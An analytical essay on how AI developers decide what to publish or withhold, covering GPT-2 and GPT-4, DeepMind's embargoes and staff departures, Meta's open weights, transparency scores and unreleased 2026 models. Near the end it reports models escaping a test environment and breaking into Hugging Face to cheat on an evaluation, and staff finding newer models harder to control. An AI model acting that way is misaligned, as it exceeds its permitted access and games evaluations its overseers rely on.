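OpenAI had run into a mild form of the problem with its Charter promise when it tried to find out how far other organisations had got in reproducing GPT-2. It reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that this was hard to tell because those organisations kept their results private. Conversations with them were also difficult to arrange, because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to ask. Estimating a secret AGI project's chance of success would be much harder, because GPT-2 was a model that OpenAI had already described in public.

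### What OpenAI found, and what critics thought

When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for doing so and no actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Readers in the Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

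The finding on misuse is weak evidence for or against the delay. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and for those nine months most people had access only to the smaller versions. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

Many researchers had suspected the second explanation from the start. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. VentureBeat noted that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to its hinting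 at dangers without backing them up.

The charges of hype and of harm to research partly conflict, because if GPT-2 was nothing special, outside researchers lost little by not having it. EFF's complaint is harder to answer, because outside OpenAI, only the partners it had chosen could use the full model to test whether its fears were justified.

OpenAI replied that GPT-2 was a rehearsal for more powerful models. Other groups had released larger models by November, so the last stage of the release can have protected very little, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers of future models a complete test case. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had also defended withholding the model, because researchers need to get used to considering misuse before they release anything.

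A rehearsal makes sense when mistakes do little harm, and OpenAI did learn how to share a model under a legal agreement and how poorly detection worked. But it learned little about withholding a model that nobody else can reproduce, since several groups could reproduce this one. The rehearsal also gave people who thought the first warning was a publicity stunt less reason to believe the next one.

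### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Gokaslan objected that such delays in software security often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons from software apply to AI.

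A publication helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have had the knowledge anyway. For example, if an amateur has a 5% chance of being able to use a paper and no chance of making the discovery alone, publication raises the amateur's chance of having a working method by 5 percentage points. A skilled criminal gang with an 80% chance of being able to use the paper and a 10% chance of making the discovery itself would gain 72 points. A state agency that could certainly use the paper, but had a 90% chance of making the discovery alone, would gain only 10. Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

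Who benefits from a release depends on what the developer publishes. Code helps people who lack the skill to write it from a paper's description, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders also need to be able to use the knowledge, and they gain little if they would have had it anyway. An effective defence has to exist and reach everyone at risk. This often works well in software. When a researcher finds a flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely, and send it out as an automatic update. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it after a short delay often does more good than harm.

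Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A program might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms.

False alarms were also a problem in detecting GPT-2's text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then among 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Publishing a detector can also help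 attackers. The Grover team found that the text left after filtering with its detector was harder to detect. OpenAI released its detector anyway and acknowledged that this would make evasion easier.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure the effect. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, which could outweigh a loss of security. Their argument depends on AI misuse exploiting social habits that nobody can patch, so it is less convincing for a model that finds flaws in software.

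They reject the common excuse that a result may as well be published because another group will soon publish it. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. Joliot would have disagreed in 1939, since he saw no point in withholding results unless every capable laboratory did the same.

### The GPT-4 report

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could take in images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives detailed test results, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. But OpenAI withheld the model's architecture (including its size), the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like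 GPT-4".

| | GPT-2 when announced, 2019 | GPT-4 when announced, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Amount and method of collection published, dataset withheld | Only a mention of public and licensed sources |
| Training method | Described in a paper | Only a general outline |
| Weights | Small version released, full version nine months later | Withheld, with no plan to release them |
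| Public use of the full model | None | Through OpenAI's products |

The report does include a graph of GPT-4's final loss. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI trained small models using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to their results, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, loss falls as computing power grows, but it never falls below c. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

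The graph showed that OpenAI could forecast the result of a very expensive training run, but OpenAI drew it to reveal little else. It gave the computing used to train GPT-4 a value of 1 and showed the figures for smaller models as fractions of that, so readers could not work out the actual amount. It measured loss on its own private code, so other laboratories could not test their models on the same text.

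Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, told Fortune that the company's secrecy in 2023 was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* quotes him as saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong". He expected safety to become a more important reason for secrecy later, arguing that AI would at some point become so powerful that giving it away would be unwise.

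Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said the 98-page paper proudly disclosed nothing about its training set. Others complained that the secrecy made it harder to replicate the work and to develop safeguards against the threats such systems pose, according to a Verge article reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. OpenAI said it was committed to independent audits. It also planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

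### Competition and safety as motives

OpenAI would have kept quiet about GPT-4 whether it wanted to protect its lead or feared misuse, so its silence alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. The specific details it withheld are better evidence of its priorities.

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's size and method, which were useful to rival laboratories, but withheld the weights, which a spammer with little money could have used. That fits a fear of misuse. In 2023 it also withheld GPT-4's size, computing power and training method, which would have been useless to a spammer. Those details would mainly have helped well-funded laboratories that could pay for a similar training run but had not worked out how to do it, and most of these were OpenAI's competitors. The omissions therefore fit the commercial motive better. Sutskever's explanation also put competition before safety, and it is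 more believable because safety would have been the more flattering reason to put first.

OpenAI could answer that helping competitors is itself dangerous. It had warned in its Charter of a race without time for precautions, and Bostrom argued that publishing algorithms and code narrows the gap between competitors. A rival that knew how GPT-4 was made might build a similar model and take less care with it. This is a real concern, but it would justify withholding almost anything a competitor could use, so a company's appeal to it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

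Decisions are more informative when the safety and commercial motives conflict. A company concerned only with its lead would not share useful safety techniques with competitors, so OpenAI's long published account of GPT-4's risks and of what it had done to reduce them is some evidence of concern about safety. Its offer of technical details to outside advisers is weaker evidence, because sharing them in confidence does no commercial harm. Delaying a profitable product is stronger evidence, though less so for the models that OpenAI left unreleased in 2026, since a company can also gain by using such a model internally.

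The secrecy about GPT-4 also made promises like the one in the Charter harder to carry out. Another laboratory trying to judge whether OpenAI was two years from AGI would have started with the size of its models and the computing power behind them. If every developer withheld those figures, none could easily tell when to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, omit the promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, although the Charter was still on the company's website that June.

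## Google DeepMind and Meta: two open publishers narrow what they share

OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-4 on the transformer, a neural network design for processing language that Google researchers published in June 2017 in "Attention Is All You Need". The "T" in ChatGPT stands for "transformer" (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*). Google has since made it harder for its researchers to publish. Meta used to let anyone download its main models but now keeps some of them private.

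### What Google gave away in 2017

Most earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. For each word, it scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and mixes in information from those words in proportion.

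Suppose that in the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke," the word "it" scores 3 with "cup" and 1 with "table," ignoring the other words. The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "cup" 88% and "table" 12%. The network learns how to set the scores during training. This operation, called attention, can be written in one line of algebra, so any competent group that read the paper could build its own version.

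Google was late to profit from the idea, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

Holding back "Attention Is All You Need" for a few months would probably have changed little. ChatGPT came out 65 months after the paper. If a six-month delay had set OpenAI back by the full six months, ChatGPT would have come out in May 2023. Google had the method all that time and lost its lead because it was slow to build a product. A longer delay might have helped Google more, but other researchers were already working on attention, and the paper's authors could have taken the idea to new employers. Google later paid more than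 $2 billion to bring back one of them, Noam Shazeer, and part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

### DeepMind's rules on publishing

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers (those about systems that produce text, images and the like) that it considered "strategic".

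The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who said the changes were meant to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

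According to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. That reply is compatible with an embargo. Seven insiders' accounts make it credible that the rules exist, but they can't establish how many papers DeepMind delayed or blocked.

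Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly. This could mislead readers more than an embargo, which only delays publication. Suppose, hypothetically, that DeepMind compares Gemini, Google's main family of models, with rival models 20 times, and Gemini wins ten. If the company publishes nine of the wins and three of the losses, Gemini will win 75% of the published comparisons. Readers who know about the practice still have to guess how much to discount the results.

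Sherwood News also reports that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is harder to explain as protecting an advantage, since exposing a competitor's faults would normally help Google. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would retaliate by publishing weaknesses in Gemini.

Iris.ai chief executive Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold2. Her concern is broader than the reported embargo, which applies to generative AI.

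Google has also been slow to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in 2025 and published a six-page model card, which describes the model and its test results, three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the lawmakers complained in a letter that Google had broken a public commitment and that the card contained nothing substantial about outside testing. Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The names of outside testers would be of little use to a competitor, so the wish to protect Gemini's methods poorly explains Google's silence.

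### Notice periods and non-compete clauses

An embargo on papers achieves little if the researchers who wrote them can join a competitor the following week. Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running very large experiments, and an ability to attract other scientists.

DeepMind uses employment contracts to delay staff from joining competitors. A non-compete clause bars them from working for a competitor for a period after they resign. During "garden leave", the company keeps paying them to stay away from work. Al-Sibai reports in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* that some DeepMind staff in Britain get six months of garden leave and a smaller number get up to a year.

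Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape their noncompete terms. Some of them also wanted jobs, so he had an interest in the matter. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google told Business Insider its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively.

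The shorter garden leave and the embargo on papers both last six months, so a researcher who resigned on the day DeepMind embargoed a paper could start at a competitor at about the time the paper came out. The match may be a coincidence, but a much shorter leave would have weakened the embargo. Six months can make a particular trick out of date, but the judgement that Axios describes loses much less of its value, and a competitor still gets it when the leave ends.

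Whether a non-compete can be enforced also depends on where people work. British courts can enforce one if it is reasonable. In California, where Google has its headquarters, non-competes are unenforceable, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. TechRepublic reports that some British researchers were considering a move to California for this reason.

### Researchers leaving DeepMind

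Researchers have been leaving anyway. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, the same week Shazeer's departure became public. In August Jeff Dean, the company's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a start-up.

Nolan published Zeki Data's figures on the wider pattern. Zeki, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, used public information compiled in August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. People who put little about themselves online may be missing, so the totals could be too low.

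In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 that ratio had fallen to about two. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hiring in the region made up of Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

DeepMind is therefore still growing. Its number of specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound probably rose in the past year, though they became a smaller share of the staff. They made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of those who joined, which Zeki calls a net loss. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures.

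Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that the decline "coincided" with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the limits were a direct reason for some researchers to leave. But the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the rules rather than to other events in those three years. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their stock market listings, low morale, and frustration at Google's place in the race. Many had joined to do open-ended research but ended up building products.

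Where people went is evidence that publication rules were not the main reason they left. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company is known for sharing its methods. Someone who resigned mainly to publish freely would gain little by going there. The 40% who went somewhere other than Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta may include more people who left for that reason, since several well-known researchers founded their own companies.

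A better test would compare departures before and after the embargo among people whose papers it covered and those whose papers it did not. DeepMind is gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which are probably less affected by an embargo on generative AI. That is consistent with the embargo driving people away, but it would also happen if competitors paid most for experts in language models, so the comparison would have to allow for pay.

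### Meta's change of policy

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing the weights of its Llama models in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue. Meta had often had to build its services within limits set by Apple, and it wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed technology. He also argued that adversaries were good at espionage and could steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deprive smaller companies and universities of access.

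A year later he was more cautious. His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, said that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights, but in August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

Meta had already begun to disclose less about its models while it was still releasing their weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025. In 2024 Meta had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total running time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing Meta used, but not how quickly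 it could train another model of the same size, because the same total would take 31 days on 10,000 chips or about 10 days on 30,000.

DeepMind's embargo on papers mostly affects its competitors, which can afford to use a new training method. If Meta stops releasing its best weights, universities and small companies lose a model they could have modified and run on their own computers, whereas a rich competitor can train one itself. Neither company can take back what it has already released. Anyone who has downloaded Llama can keep using it, and anyone can still build on the transformer design that Google published.

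### Disclosure scores across companies

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model: 34 about the resources used to build it, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

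| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 17-point drop in the average exaggerates the change. Four companies joined the index in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), and their scores averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by five or six points.

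Only nine questions were unchanged, and some of the others became stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). When a company refused, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and those companies scored about half as much on average. This may explain some of Mistral's fall, since it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

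Meta's fall is more convincing evidence of reduced disclosure, because Google and Meta both wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new questions, yet Google lost 6 points and Meta lost 29. Some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025.

The index mainly measures how well a company documents its main model, and it barely covers the policies for which the two companies drew most attention. Only one of the 100 questions is about whether the weights are open, so closing them would by itself lower Meta's score by only one point. No question covers whether researchers may publish their findings, so DeepMind could embargo every paper it writes and keep its score.

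Google gave Wan and colleagues reasons for withholding some information. It said competitors could work out its approach from the amount of computing used in training, combined with a model's size and design, and that these details could also help attackers. It also worried that people who knew its data sources might plant harmful material in them. Anthropic responded to 27 questions by saying only that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

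### Whether companies open what they do not sell

Commercial interest seems to explain both companies' choices, since a firm can share work it does not sell but has reason to withhold work it hopes to lead with. In 2017 Google earned its money from advertising and had no chatbot to protect. By 2025 it was competing through Gemini, and the embargo applied to generative AI. Meta gave away Llama when it was not in the business of selling access to models. The French company Mistral released the weights of an early model, Mistral 7B, but withheld the weights of Mistral Medium 3 and sold access to that model.

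IBM is an exception. It sells AI to businesses, releases the weights of its Granite models and discloses almost everything the index covers, including an estimated cost of $10 million for one Granite model. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. DeepSeek also released the weights of its main model.

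Llama 4 is a problem for the other half of the explanation because it was Meta's main model in 2025, and Meta still released its weights. Meta may have begun to hope for a lead only later, but outsiders can't infer that hope from the decision to close a model and also use it to explain the decision. The explanation needs evidence that was visible before the decision, such as whether the company charges for access to the model or has told investors to expect revenue from it.

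In its 2025 statement, Meta cited safety instead. Either motive would lead Meta to give away weaker models and keep the strongest, because weaker models are usually both less dangerous and less valuable. Muse Glimmer therefore can't show which motive Meta is acting on, even if it is much weaker than the models Meta keeps closed. As with GPT-4, what the company publishes about the risks of its closed models would be better evidence. Its record with Llama 4 was poor, with the 2025 index giving Meta one point out of five for information about risks and none for what it had done during training to reduce them.

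## The strongest models of 2026: limited release and use inside the company

OpenAI hid how it had made GPT-4, but anyone could pay to use the model and judge it for themselves. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models that the public could not use. Outsiders knew about them only from test results, the mathematics they had produced, and what employees told reporters.

A company can use a model internally long before it sells it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview late in its development. Many researchers call a deployment internal only if nobody outside the company can use the model. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other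 models. Their definition is more useful for judging a rival, because a model that speeds up its developer's research still does so after customers get access.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

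The plan relies on Shevlane and Dafoe's point that a patch can often remove a software flaw completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that programmers can repair 100 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, they can find 400 unrepaired flaws instead of 1,000. The benefit is smaller if users are slow to install updates, and software makers outside the programme may get little help.

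Google is one of the partners even though it competes with Anthropic in AI, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not restrict Mythos mainly to keep it from rivals.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos and reported a large jump in cyber ability before release. It said that before staff could use the model widely, it had spent 24 hours testing whether Mythos would act against its developers' intentions. It also reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive on average.

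Even if that figure is right, Anthropic's research would speed up less than fourfold. If half of a project's time is staff work and half is waiting for experiments, doing the staff work four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. If staff work takes up nine-tenths of the time, the project goes about three times as fast. A competitor who reads Anthropic's figure doesn't know how the time is split, so they could easily overestimate or underestimate Anthropic's lead.

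### OpenAI's mathematics model

OpenAI gave outsiders less information. In September 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to write it in a form a computer could check and verify it.

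On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results, from geometry to theoretical computer science. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the same model had produced them and that it was "working to responsibly release the model". It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service it already sells.

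OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, but some groups may cover several. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model fails mostly on harder problems or on particular kinds of mathematics.

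Much of the checking depends on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean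 proof.

A Lean check covers the code but not the paper published with it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

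On 26 October OpenAI announced another result but withheld the proof. It said its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while they checked it. They released the Lean code first, and the manuscript about a month after the announcement.

Once the code was out, critics could examine what OpenAI had proved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that OpenAI had only a weak kind of existence proof. The official description of the Millennium problem excludes that kind unless the solver also establishes further properties. The post is hostile to OpenAI, but its main objection rests on a public document. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, reports that the physicists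 defended the delay as a duty to check such an important claim before distributing it. OpenAI did not wait before announcing the result, which weakens that defence.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, as Anthropic described in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

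On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had worked on it for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He did not name the version of Claude in the announcement, as International Business Times noted that day in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The outlet's later article *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as an internal version.

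The first news stories treated the proof as an unverified claim, but this is out of date. The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

| What they checked | How |
|---|---|
| The code states the hypothesis correctly | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it |
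| The code runs without errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Each step is valid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Using several checkers matters because any one of them might contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in another version.

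On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, the more compact about 76,000 lines long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors.

The proof is therefore very probably correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page account of the ideas still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules, which predate AI of this kind, require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

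A checked proof that solves a famous problem is unusually good evidence that a company has a strong model. Outsiders can test the proof without seeing the model or trusting the company, and a company with a weak model could hardly produce one. OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement was much weaker evidence while the manuscript and code were secret.

But readers can learn little from the proof about how Claude and Alpöge divided the work. Alpöge has said he steered Claude towards a promising approach and that it then made advances beyond his own command of the subject. Outsiders have to take his word for this, and they don't know how much computing Claude used or how many other problems it failed on. They also took his word that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but three days after the announcement he said this had been a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

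### The Axios report of 24 November

A few days later Axios published Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources also said the newest models were becoming harder to supervise and control.

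Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Another option, according to Business Today's account of the report, was to sell products for business, science and mathematics that use a model without giving the public its full capabilities.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might move more slowly or withhold work even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has stronger unreleased models.

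The report has two dozen sources, so it is hard to dismiss as the complaint of one or two unhappy employees. But Mills does not say how many worked at each company, what their jobs were or how many held each opinion. At a company with 5,000 staff, a dozen worried sources could be among 50 employees who share their concern, or among 2,000. The headline also goes further than the article. It calls the models "too powerful to ever release", while the article describes an unresolved debate.

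The report also does not measure how much stronger the unreleased models are. It gives no test scores, model names or rate of misbehaviour. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's manuscripts support the claim that the models are powerful, but provide no evidence on whether a release would be safe.

### Why a company might keep a model to itself

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 gave several reasons for withholding a model, and each reason would lead a company to behave differently.

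A company that fears misuse can give the model only to people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or release a version that refuses dangerous requests. Choosing users carefully helps much less if the company fears that the model itself will behave unreliably, and in that case it should also restrict use by its own staff. OpenAI has reason to worry about unreliable behaviour. It has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

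If a model were expensive to run, a company would charge a high price or limit the number of users. This does not explain much about OpenAI's mathematics model if the average result really took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. But for Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model working on a task with some independence, and mathematicians who had worked on the problem alleged that the company spent about $15 million on computing. A company short of chips may also be unable to serve millions of customers, even if each use of the model costs little.

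A company that fears distillation has a reason to publish selected results and hide most of the reasoning that competitors could train on. OpenAI published 722 finished manuscripts but only ten summaries of reasoning. This could reflect that fear, but it could also reflect a wish to show off the results, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was guarding against distillation.

A company that wants a research advantage would use its own model heavily and tell competitors as little as possible about it. Mythos was useful to Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic announced it, published its test results and let Google use it. Anthropic may still have valued the head start its staff had before April.

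A company can have several motives for withholding a model, so a single decision rarely shows which one mattered most. What the company does after one of its stated obstacles disappears is better evidence. If OpenAI gets enough chips to serve the mathematics model and still withholds it, cost was probably not the main reason. If Anthropic had kept Mythos from everyone even after its partners had repaired their software, its fear of hackers would be a less convincing explanation.

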